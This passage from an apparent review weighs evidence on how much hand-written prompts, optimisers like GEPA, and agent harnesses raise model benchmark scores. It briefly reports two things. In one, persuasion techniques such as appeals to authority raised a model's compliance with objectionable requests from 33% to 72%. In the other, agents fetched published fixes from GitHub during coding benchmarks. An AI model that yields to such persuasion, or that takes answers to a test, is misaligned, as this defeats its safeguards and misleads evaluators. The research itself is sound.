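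The forecast's tenfold annual growth is also not evidence that people were finding better prompts at that rate. Its only two prompting entries are few-shot prompting, from May 2020, and chain-of-thought prompting, from January 2022. After that the prompting total stays at 45, and all further growth comes from the other four classes. The classes overlap somewhat, since many scaffolds work by prompting a model repeatedly.

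Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously. They had not separated better techniques from greater spending on them, and they expected diminishing returns on any one model, since no enhancement could plausibly make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They concluded that the measure has "serious flaws" and tentatively recommended tracking raw performance instead, especially over long periods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a lower estimate, citing an informal figure from Anthropic of a threefold improvement a year from post-training enhancements. It also notes that nearly all the enhancements in the original survey date from 2022 and 2023, a short period from which to project a trend.

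### Whether "5 to 20 times" still applies

In an often-quoted line from their online summary, Davidson and colleagues write that some enhancements offer gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. Further down the page, they give a typical range of 5 to 30. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarizes the result as about 5, while Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite the paper for gains of 10 to 100 from some techniques. These are all summaries of the same survey. The "less than 1%" covers only the one-time cost, not the running cost, and is not true of every technique (Minerva's figure is 10%). None of the ranges is specific to prompting, for which the paper's own estimates run from 1.2 to more than 67.

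In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100. Results from Anthropic's models suggested that roughly half of this gain came from the training and half from letting the model reason for longer, which made its output 10 to 20 times as long.

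The estimate of 10 comes from comparing differently trained models, and doesn't measure what a user could add to either of them with a better prompt. Its closeness to the 9 for chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 therefore doesn't show that the old gain has survived. The new estimate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI had to guess which models were reasoning versions of which others, and ignored improvements in pre-training. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning.

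The older figure can't be applied to 2026 models because it compares enhanced models with plain ones, and developers now build several of those enhancements into their products. Asking a reasoning model to think step by step adds less than it did with GPT-3, though experiments are needed to measure how much less.

The unit has also become harder to use. It relies on more training compute producing a better model, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The performance p in the first step is also no longer a single number. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's compute during a test changes its measured capability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*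 (2026) treats its own scores as a lower bound, since a better scaffold or more elicitation could raise them.

The broader claim that developers can improve models greatly without a larger pre-training run has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes continued improvement to new techniques applied after initial training and to letting models use more compute while they answer. The range of 5 to 20 times could easily be too high for a change of wording alone, but it could now be too low for enhancements as a whole. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that enhancements scale much further with reasoning models, because a developer can often get more capability by using more computation per answer, and Gundlach and colleagues note that agent scaffolds have become far more complex.

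## How much hand-written prompts change task performance

Premise 2 is that better prompts improve a model's performance across many tasks. The compute-equivalent gains for 2020 to 2023 suggest that they once did, but a small change in score can look enormous on that measure. Raw scores are easier to interpret, and researchers have now compared hand-written prompts on several generations of models.

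### Early results

In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 with few-shot prompting instead of fine-tuning it for each task. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, the largest version answered 64% of questions correctly without examples in the prompt and 71% with them. Prompting sometimes came close to matching fine-tuning and required no extra training. According to *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026), this made it the cheapest way to get specialised behaviour from a model.

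Larger gains followed in 2022. Wei and colleagues at Google added written working to the solved examples in the prompt, and PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 18% to 57%. Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with "Let's think step by step", and an OpenAI model's score rose from 10% to 41% on GSM8K and from 18% to 79% on an easier arithmetic test. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), these results suggested that prompt design is "a major determinant of observed capability".

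In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spaces and separators. For one version of Llama 2, performance differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. Results like these gave prompting its reputation as a source of capability, but they come from models that are now more than three years old.

### Three measures of a prompt's effect

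The 76 points and the rise from 18% to 79% measure different things. Suppose someone tries five prompts on a benchmark, and the model scores 30%, 58%, 64%, 66% and 68%. The 64% came from the prompt a competent user would write without much thought, so that prompt is a sensible default.

- The *spread* is the distance between the best and worst prompts, here 38 points.
- The *gain over a default* is the distance between the best prompt and the sensible default, here 4 points.
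- The *carry-over gain* is how far the winning prompt beats the default on a task or model that played no part in choosing it. It could be 4 points again, or nothing, or a loss.

Let A(p) be the accuracy with prompt p, and A′(p) the accuracy on the new task or model. Then:

spread = A(best) − A(worst)

gain over a default = A(best) − A(default)

carry-over gain = A′(best) − A′(default)

The spread matters when comparing models, since an unlucky choice of prompt can make a good model look bad. But it is little evidence for or against premise 2, because adding a worse prompt to the list increases the spread without improving the model's best result. The gain over a default prompt and the carry-over gain are both relevant to the premise. The carry-over gain shows whether the improvement extends to "many tasks" or only one.

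The sensible baseline also changes over time. In 2022, a plain question was a fair baseline, and models often answered it immediately. Many later models show their working without being asked, so an experiment that tells them not to compares the prompt with a baseline that is worse than ordinary use.

When people choose the prompt that scores best on a set of questions and report its score on those same questions, luck inflates its gain over the default. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly with any of ten prompts, the best score among them on 200 questions will typically be about 55%. Zhang and Zhang (2026) report a real case in *RCCM*. On 30 mathematics questions, a small Qwen model got 27 right when the prompt asked for concise reasoning and 24 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. On the remaining 470 questions, it got 322 right with the concise prompt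 and 339 with the ordinary one.

### What rewording does

Studies of prompt wording mostly measure how much scores vary between phrasings. *The Wording Effect* proposes that benchmarks report the worst, usual and best accuracy across rewordings that keep the meaning, instead of a single number. *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that leading models are sensitive to prompts in much the same way as smaller ones. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU by about 2%, and the variation was large enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard. The loss from typing errors doesn't show that polishing the prompt would have produced a gain. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), five paraphrases of the system prompt made only a modest difference to a small reasoning model's score in mathematics.

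*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) tested whether rewording prompts improves performance, using 26 types of paraphrase across 120 tasks. Average gains over the starting prompt were 6.4% in writing titles, 6.0% in completing text and 6.3% in summarising. These gains are real but small compared with the 2022 figures. None of the three tasks has a single right answer, so part of the gain may come from answers whose wording happens to be closer to the reference answers.

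In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), the spread in performance across prompts differs clearly from the gain over a default prompt. Models rated the research quality of 2,780 journal articles from one star to four, using only their titles and abstracts. One academic had already rated all the articles, and the study measured how well each model's ranking matched his, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The 58 prompts were similar in meaning, but some replaced "score" with "grade", for example, or allowed fractional ratings.

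With Google's Gemma 3, the weakest group of prompts averaged 0.17 and the best group reached 0.40. Versions of the standard prompt averaged 0.37, so nearly all of this gap came from prompts that did worse than the standard one. This comparison is rough because the standard prompt often produced a written review instead of a score, and the study could not count those articles. Llama 4 Scout varied most, from 0.03 with its worst prompt to 0.40 with its best, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 varied much less.

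The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. ChatGPT 4.1-mini scored 0.32 with its worst prompt, while DeepSeek R1 scored 0.26 with its best. Averaging the scores from many prompts improved results most reliably, reaching 0.45 on Llama 4 Scout. But for most of the models this compared 58 answers with one, and repeating a single prompt 58 times would probably have helped too. In a fairer comparison on Gemma 3, ten answers to differently worded prompts beat ten answers to the best single wording in 11 of 15 groups.

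### Asking a model to reason

"Think step by step" produced the largest early gains, so its effect on later models is a good test of premise 2. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested it on eight models. They asked each model the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, repeating each question 25 times under each of three conditions: with a request to think step by step, with an instruction to answer "without any explanation or thinking", and with nothing added.

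Asking the five non-reasoning models to think step by step raised their average accuracy compared with telling them to answer directly. Accuracy rose 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4 for GPT-4o mini, though the last gain was not statistically significant. Answers took 35% to 600% longer. The effect on the three reasoning models was small. Accuracy rose 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini but fell 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and answers took 20% to 80% longer.

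Even the larger figures overstate what a user would gain, because they compare asking a model to reason in steps with forbidding it to, and few users forbid it. Many of the models reasoned in steps without being asked, and Meincke and colleagues found that explicitly asking those models to do so had little effect. Most of the apparent benefit of asking therefore came from comparing it with a prompt that made the models perform worse. This is what one would expect if developers had trained the models to reason in steps by default.

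Asking for steps also made some models less consistent. When Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions a model got right in all 25 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 17.2 points. Longer reasoning gives a model more places to go wrong on a question it would otherwise get right. Even rare errors lower this score noticeably, since a model that is right 99% of the time gets 25 attempts in a row right only 78% of the time (0.99^25). Whether the prompt is better therefore depends on whether the user needs a good average or the right answer every time.

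In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of tasks, taking seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and medicine from HELM, a public system for comparing models. HELM's usual prompt for these benchmarks has no solved examples and does not ask for reasoning. The researchers first moved the same instruction into a new layout, then added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

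| Model | HELM's prompt | New layout | New layout and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 |

Each figure is uncertain by a little over 3 points either way. Asking for reasoning helped every model except o3-mini, which did slightly better without it. The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, gained about 10 points over the new layout alone. Using each model's highest-scoring prompt, Aali and colleagues put the total gain at 12.6 points for Qwen3 4B and 2.3 for o3-mini. Both totals are slightly inflated because the best prompt was picked after the scores were known. Once the prompt asked for reasoning, prompt optimisers added almost nothing to the average.

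The gains varied by task. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculations from a patient's notes, prompting raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 21% to 35%. The reasoning model o3-mini scored about 34% under every prompt, so prompting gave Claude roughly the benefit that o3-mini had already gotten from training. Prompts made little difference to most models on a test of spotting errors in medical notes, and Aali and colleagues suspect the models lacked the knowledge the task required. Several models already scored near 90% on a set of medical exam questions, so they had little room to improve.

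On HELM's version of GPQA, changing only the prompt's layout raised o3-mini's score from 58% to 67% and Llama 3.3's from 40% to 56%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 46% to 42%. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the change added less than one point, so the Llama result on GPQA alone could make it look much more effective than it is.

### Roles, tips and threats

Another common tip is to give the model a role, such as "You are a world-class physics expert". A later Wharton report tested this on six models with about 500 difficult questions in science, engineering and law. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports no consistent gain from expert roles, even when the expert's subject matched the question. Any gains were small and limited to particular models.

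Bad roles affected performance more than good ones. Telling a model to answer as a toddler reduced accuracy in four of the six models. Giving a model the wrong expertise sometimes led it to refuse on the grounds that it wasn't qualified, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. Accuracy therefore varied clearly between roles, but there was almost no gain over using no role. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, still recommends roles for controlling an answer's tone and presentation, which these accuracy tests did not measure.

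The same group tested prompts that threaten the model or offer it payment, which some users strongly recommend. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* summarises the result as no significant improvement on difficult benchmarks. Performance on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but nobody could predict which question would benefit from which prompt. This may explain why people still recommend these prompts. Someone who adds a threat and sees a wrong answer become right has seen a real change, but will probably see the reverse on another question.

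Hand-written prompts had a much larger effect on what a model would agree to do. In another experiment by the group, persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33% to 72%. The techniques made the model no better at any task, but they gave users responses they would otherwise not have received.

### The rise from 37% to 90%

The best recent evidence for large gains appears to be *PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A longer, more structured prompt raised the average score of seven open models on a logic puzzle from 37.4% to 90.0%. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 24% to 84%, and the largest, with 120 billion, from 58% to 96%. No other recent study covered here found gains nearly as large, so the puzzle and the default prompt deserve a careful look.

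The puzzle is N-Queens, in which a player places N chess queens on an N × N board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Solving it from an empty board is hard, but Xu and colleagues gave the models a board with all but one queen in place and asked for the column of the last. On an 8 × 8 board, for example, the first seven queens might stand in columns 1, 5, 8, 6, 3, 7 and 2. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the last queen must go in column 4, the only one free. A model can therefore answer by finding the missing number, without checking any diagonals.

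The bare prompt gave the models only the board and an instruction to "place the final queen", so they had to infer the rules. Guessing would score about 14% across the board sizes tested, so the smallest model's 24% suggests that it barely understood the task. The longer prompt stated the rules, told the model to check each candidate column against every queen, specified the answer format and gave worked examples on small boards. A competent user would at least have mentioned that the queens must not attack each other. The 53-point difference is therefore closer to the gap between a poor prompt and a good one than to the gain over a sensible default. Xu and colleagues did not test a prompt that added only the rules.

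When each part of the long prompt was removed in turn, the smallest model's score fell from 84% to 59% without the checking procedure, to 65% without the rules and to 72% without the examples. Removing the format instructions lowered it by less than 5 points, even though smaller models had often given unreadable answers with the bare prompt. For the largest model, removing any one part lowered the score by no more than about 8 points. This fits the idea that a written procedure substitutes for something that larger models can do unaided.

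Two details call for caution. The worked examples used 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 boards, which also appeared in the test. A 4 × 4 board has only two solutions, so a single example could reveal the answers to half of the possible questions of that size. This overlap can't explain much of the gain, since the models still averaged 79% on 12 × 12 boards. The error analysis is harder to explain, because it attributes 80% of the remaining mistakes to diagonals and only 13% to columns, even though every wrong column already contains a queen on the task as described.

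*PRIME* also reports a rise from 26.8% to 93.8% across 86 tasks. That figure is for a system with further training and separate components for solving, checking and backtracking, so it isn't a result about prompts.

### Whether prompting techniques age

If developers train prompting techniques into their models, each technique should help newer models less. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested this on programming in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, which partly repeated an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues. They asked six models to write 218 Python functions from real software projects. Each model attempted each function three times with each of five kinds of prompt, for a total of 19,620 answers. They then excluded 23 functions for which some attempts produced no usable code.

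The table shows how many of the remaining 195 tasks each model solved on average. The "contrastive" prompt combines a request for step-by-step reasoning with two correct examples and two deliberately wrong explanations. "Reasoning in code" is a request for the model to write its steps as code.

| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Step by step | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
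| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 90 | 81 | 88 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 85 | 81 | 90 | 80 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72 | 68 | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 74 | 72 | 77 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 79 | 89 | 76 | 89 | 76 |

Examples helped the newer GPT model less, adding about eight solved tasks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and two on GPT-4o. The contrastive prompt kept its benefit, still adding nearly eight on GPT-4o, or about 4 percentage points. Asking for steps helped neither GPT model. In the Qwen pair, examples hurt the older model and slightly helped the newer one. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that whether a prompting technique becomes less useful on newer models depends on the model family. The Mistral pair is weak evidence about the effect of a model's age because one model has 7 billion parameters and the other has 123 billion.

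The newest GPT model in the replication is GPT-4o, from 2024. Rudyk and colleagues chose only models whose training data ended before the tasks were published in February 2024, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers. None of the six models is a reasoning model. The researchers cite other work in which o1-mini, an early reasoning model, often did as well with a simple request as with an elaborate prompt, and the Wharton and HELM results are consistent with this. The table therefore doesn't measure how current models respond to prompts.

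Differences of a few tasks are also weak evidence that one prompt is better than another. On the same 195 tasks, Khojah and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 47.7% with the plain request and 51.6% with examples. In the replication, it solved 42.3% and 43.6%. The two teams used nominally the same prompts and model, yet their results differed by 5 to 8 points, which is more than any prompt added to GPT-4o's score in the replication. The benefit of examples also shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3.

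### Whether a good prompt carries over to another model

A prompt that works on only one model adds little to capabilities in general, and it may stop being useful when the developer replaces that model. In the study of 58 article-rating prompts, the correlation between how well the prompts worked on one model and how well they worked on another ranged from −0.68, for Gemma 3 and ChatGPT 4.1-mini, to 0.52, for Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. Most of the correlations were weak. Gemma 3 did better when the prompt didn't mention that it was seeing only a title and abstract, whereas ChatGPT did better when the prompt included this. A prompt tuned on Gemma 3 would have been one of the worse choices for ChatGPT.

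Zhang and Zhang found similar reversals in mathematics. One of their prompts asked for very brief notes at each step instead of full chain-of-thought reasoning. On the same 120 questions, it raised the number of right answers from 83 to 98 for Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, but lowered it from 88 to 56 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On Phi, the prompt corrected 20 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong, while on Qwen it corrected 5 and made 37 wrong. Another prompt left Qwen's score at 88 because it corrected ten answers and made ten others wrong. A prompt that doesn't change the score can therefore still be useful to anyone who can tell in advance which questions it suits.

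Zhang and Zhang also looked into why brevity helped Phi. In a separate test that limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), a request for concise reasoning raised Phi's score on 60 questions from 28 to 40, even though Phi did not follow the instruction to use at most three short lines. On 13 of these questions, Phi ran out of tokens under the full reasoning prompt but finished under the concise one, and 12 of the 13 went from wrong to right. On a new set of 60 questions, Zhang and Zhang instead reserved the last 128 tokens for a final answer. Phi then got 50 or 51 right, compared with 38 under the full reasoning prompt and 41 under the concise one. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from letting the model finish, which a change of settings did at least as well.

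Some prompts are less fragile. The long N-Queens prompt helped all seven models, but it consists largely of instructions for N-Queens and would be useless for most other tasks. Asking a model to reason step by step has the best evidence of working across both tasks and models, since it raised the average scores of all five non-reasoning models in the HELM study. Developers have also built this technique into their products more thoroughly than any other, so adding it to a prompt now helps the strongest models least.

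Prompts can still help a strong model by giving it information it would otherwise lack. In the original programming study by Khojah and colleagues, one of the two most useful additions was the function's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. Even a more capable model needs the signature if other code depends on it. But each signature helps with only one function in one project, so the next task needs a new one.

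## What automatic prompt optimisation and agent software add

Hand-written prompts now add little to the best models on most tasks, but few people test more than a handful of versions. A prompt optimiser tests many more and records what went wrong with each. A harness can change the tools, the memory and the number of steps as well as the wording. If premise 2 still holds for current models, the clearest evidence should come from optimisers and harnesses.

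### How an optimiser rewrites a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes an optimiser that revises a prompt by having a language model read a record of the prompt's failures.

1. The user supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of examples and a program that scores the answers. GEPA splits the examples into a group for learning and a group for choosing between prompts.
2. It runs the prompt on a few learning examples and records the model's reasoning, its use of tools, its answers and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
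3. A language model receives the prompt together with this record, works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same few examples. If the score has not risen, it discards the new version. If the score has risen, the new version joins a pool of candidates, and GEPA scores it on the whole group for choosing.
5. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and repeats the process until it has used up its budget. It then returns the prompt with the best average score.

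In the last step, GEPA may choose to revise a prompt that does not have the highest average score. Suppose that prompt A succeeds on examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B on examples 1 and 4, and prompt C on examples 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A succeeds on the same examples and also on example 3. It keeps B, despite B's lower average than A, because only B succeeds on example 4. A is among the best prompts on three examples and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. In a comparison on four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, against 6.1 when the optimiser always revised the current best prompt.

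One of the test systems answers questions that require two searches. The starting prompt for writing the second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's final version runs to more than a page. It states that a first search has already taken place and instructs the model to look for what that search missed. In its example, the summary covers one small parish but the question concerns the whole region, so the model should search for the region's population.

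### The reported gains

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with two small models. The table gives percentage scores on questions not used in the optimisation.

| Task | Qwen3 8B, starting prompt | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, starting prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing two searches (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
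| Getting outside help without revealing private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 54.8 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on each task with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. This raised its average score by 3.7 points and took 24,000 runs per task. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, raised the average by 9.6 points with between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs. Reinforcement learning did better only on AIME, where it reached 38%.

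However, these gains are over a very bare default. The starting prompt for the second search left out the fact that there had been a first one, which a competent user would have included. That task accounts for 31 of the 73 points that GPT-4.1 Mini gained across the six tasks, and without it the average gain falls from 12.2 to 8.4 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain there amounts to three more problems solved.

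Optimisers can also make a prompt worse. MIPROv2, an older optimiser, lowered Qwen's AIME score from 27% to 20%, and a variant of GEPA that merges parts of different candidates lowered its IFBench score from 37% to 28%. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that lower performance, it found one with irrelevant trivia about honey and the Nile that cut GPT-5 Mini's AIME score from 76% to 10%, a far larger change than any improvement in the table.

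Evidence conflicts on whether optimised prompts carry over to other models. Prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, about three quarters of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Beyond the Answer* (Pandey, Ye and Li, 2026) used a simplified version of GEPA to tune prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 for computer-checked algebra proofs and the science questions in GPQA. The tuned prompts raised DeepSeek's score from 92% to 100% in algebra and from 89% to 94% on GPQA. The same prompts left Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores unchanged, and a hand-written prompt gave it higher scores on both tests. They raised GPT-5.4-mini's algebra score by 11 points.

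The starting prompts may explain part of the difference. GEPA's original prompts could be improved a lot by describing the task plainly, which helps any model that lacks such a description. Pandey and colleagues started with a prompt that already contained detailed advice on proofs, so the optimiser could add mostly finer points, which are more likely to suit only one model. Their tests were also small. All their scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests 36 questions per test, and on GPQA with DeepSeek the optimised prompt beat a simple hand-written one by one question.

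### Testing against the original prompt on the same day

*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) requires every optimised prompt to beat the unoptimised one on the same day and the same examples. A company can change how it runs a model without announcing it, so if the two prompts were tested on different days, such a change could make the optimiser look better or worse than it is. Repeating an identical prompt moved the score by about 0.007 (on a scale from 0 to 1) within a day but by 0.028 between days. In one case, the same prompt scored 0.87 on a set of GPQA questions and 0.65 on the same questions 48 hours later.

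Yang and Li tried four families of optimiser. One makes random changes to separate parts of a prompt, such as the role, the examples and the output rules. Another makes similar changes but uses a profile of the model's weaknesses to decide which to favour. The other two were GEPA and ESPO. ESPO sorts proposed rewrites by strategy and selects among them by repeated resampling. The main model was qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, and the main tasks were financial analysis, extracting information from contracts, and mathematics.

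None of the four produced a statistically significant gain on that model. In financial analysis, the original prompt scored 0.667 on average, randomly changed prompts scored 0.666, and GEPA scored 0.002 above its same-day baseline. Starting the search from the profile's recommendations lowered scores sharply, with three of the financial analysis runs ending at about 0.13 or 0.14. On outside benchmarks, the model already solved all 60 AIME problems, leaving no room for improvement, and GEPA proposed changes to the GPQA prompt for 28 rounds without accepting any.

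The exception was financial analysis with a model that Yang and Li identify as gpt-6. When they reran GEPA's prompt, it scored 0.844, 0.14 above the original prompt's 0.704. The first run scored 0.891, which would have put the gain at 0.19. Part of the new prompt listed style rules that GEPA had reconstructed from the scoring program's feedback, including a warning that violations score zero. Without that part, the score fell by about 0.035. The other 0.105 came from clearer instructions about accounting terms and the order of the calculations. ESPO found no improvement on the same task and model.

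Most of the exception therefore looks like a real improvement in the work, and about a quarter of it came from learning the marking scheme. The rules learned from it benefit someone who wants reports in exactly that format, but they would not help with anyone else's financial analysis.

The null results are weaker evidence than their number suggests. On the main tasks, each final score rests on 20 examples. The narrow band of 0.007 measures how much the score varies when the same 20 examples are run again, not how much it would vary with a different 20. The standard search budget was 8, whereas Agrawal and colleagues had allowed thousands of runs, so a longer search might have found more. The contract task started at 0.977, which left almost no room for improvement.

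The evidence on gpt-6 is also incomplete. Yang and Li reached the model through a service that silently sent requests to a different model during outages, and they had to exclude five sets of results. Their broad statements about frontier reasoning models therefore rest mostly on qwen3.8-flash. They also report that optimised prompts often did better than the originals on a later collection of tasks, which included creative writing, so the lack of gains may be specific to tasks with exact answers.

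### Three kinds of headroom

Yang and Li explain their results in terms of three kinds of headroom, their word for how much a model can still improve on a task.

- *Knowledge headroom* exists where the model lacks a fact or skill. In the pens example, it might not know how many pens come in a box.
- *Physical headroom* exists where the model runs out of space, for instance because a limit cuts off its answer before it gets to the number.
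- *Protocol headroom* exists where the model can do the work but misreads the request or gives the answer in the wrong form, such as "eleven boxes" where the scoring program needs "11".

They conclude that optimising a prompt helps only with the last kind. To test physical headroom, they limited answers to 150 tokens, and scores stayed at the bottom of the scale with every optimiser. To test knowledge, they used GPQA and very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On a 30-question test from Humanity's Last Exam, every method got two or three right. GEPA added correct-looking rules about chemical notation and physics to its prompts for that exam, but the rules did not lead to more right answers.

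The distinction is useful, but it has two exceptions. A prompt can sometimes help with physical limits. Zhang and Zhang's request for concise reasoning let a small model finish answers that it would otherwise have left incomplete. A lack of knowledge also does not always rule out a gain, because the optimiser may have access to a source the model lacks. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level code for a specialised AMD chip, and its programs used only 4% of the chip's vector capacity on average. Whenever code failed, the feedback to GEPA included relevant passages from AMD's technical manuals. One prompt that GEPA built this way raised the average to 27% without further lookups in the manuals, so anyone with the prompt could use the knowledge taken from them.

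The claim about protocol headroom has the least support. Yang and Li's three headroom experiments with real models cover the other two kinds, and none deliberately gives a model a protocol problem for an optimiser to solve. The accounting instructions that helped gpt-6 are also hard to classify, because they might have corrected a misreading of the request or supplied a method the model lacked, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

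### Separating the prompt from the rest of the harness

A harness contains a prompt, often a very long one, but a gain from a new harness may come from its other parts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a set of bug-fixing tasks with one harness, SWE-Agent, and 34% with another, HAL Generalist. An evaluator who used only HAL Generalist would have underestimated what the model could do by 34 points. But the whole harness changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much a better prompt alone would have helped.

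Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested how much of the difference between harnesses could be chance by comparing the effect of changing the harness with that of rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically switched 13% of outcomes between pass and fail, as did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model switched 26%.

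Liu and Han also provide some of the best evidence on how much the prompt contributes. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions at every step, roughly 20 times as many as mini-SWE-agent, which sends about 800. Yet the two agents' pass rates showed no measurable difference when averaged over four models on a larger set of roughly 400 tasks. The gap was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Helpful instructions and unhelpful tools could have cancelled out, but when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools and then its shell in separate tests, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks each time.

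The harness did change the cost. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Tools can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to skill. In early runs with web access, the model fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

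Some pairs of model and harness did show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it does not ask a model to continue when a length limit cuts off its reply. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. The study could easily have missed smaller effects, since on 45 tasks its design would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

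### When the harness reverses the ranking of models

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The table shows how many tasks the two strongest models solved in each of four harnesses, out of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
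| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Claude leads by five tasks in OpenHands and trails by 19 in PI. In their companies' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, the models solved 31 and 35 tasks, and each did better in another harness. Each figure counts one run per task. If reruns changed 13% of outcomes here too, about eight tasks would flip, some in each direction. That could explain Claude's lead in OpenHands, but not its fall from 36 tasks there to 19 in PI. The results are therefore much better evidence that the gap between the models depends on the harness than that Claude would reliably win in OpenHands.

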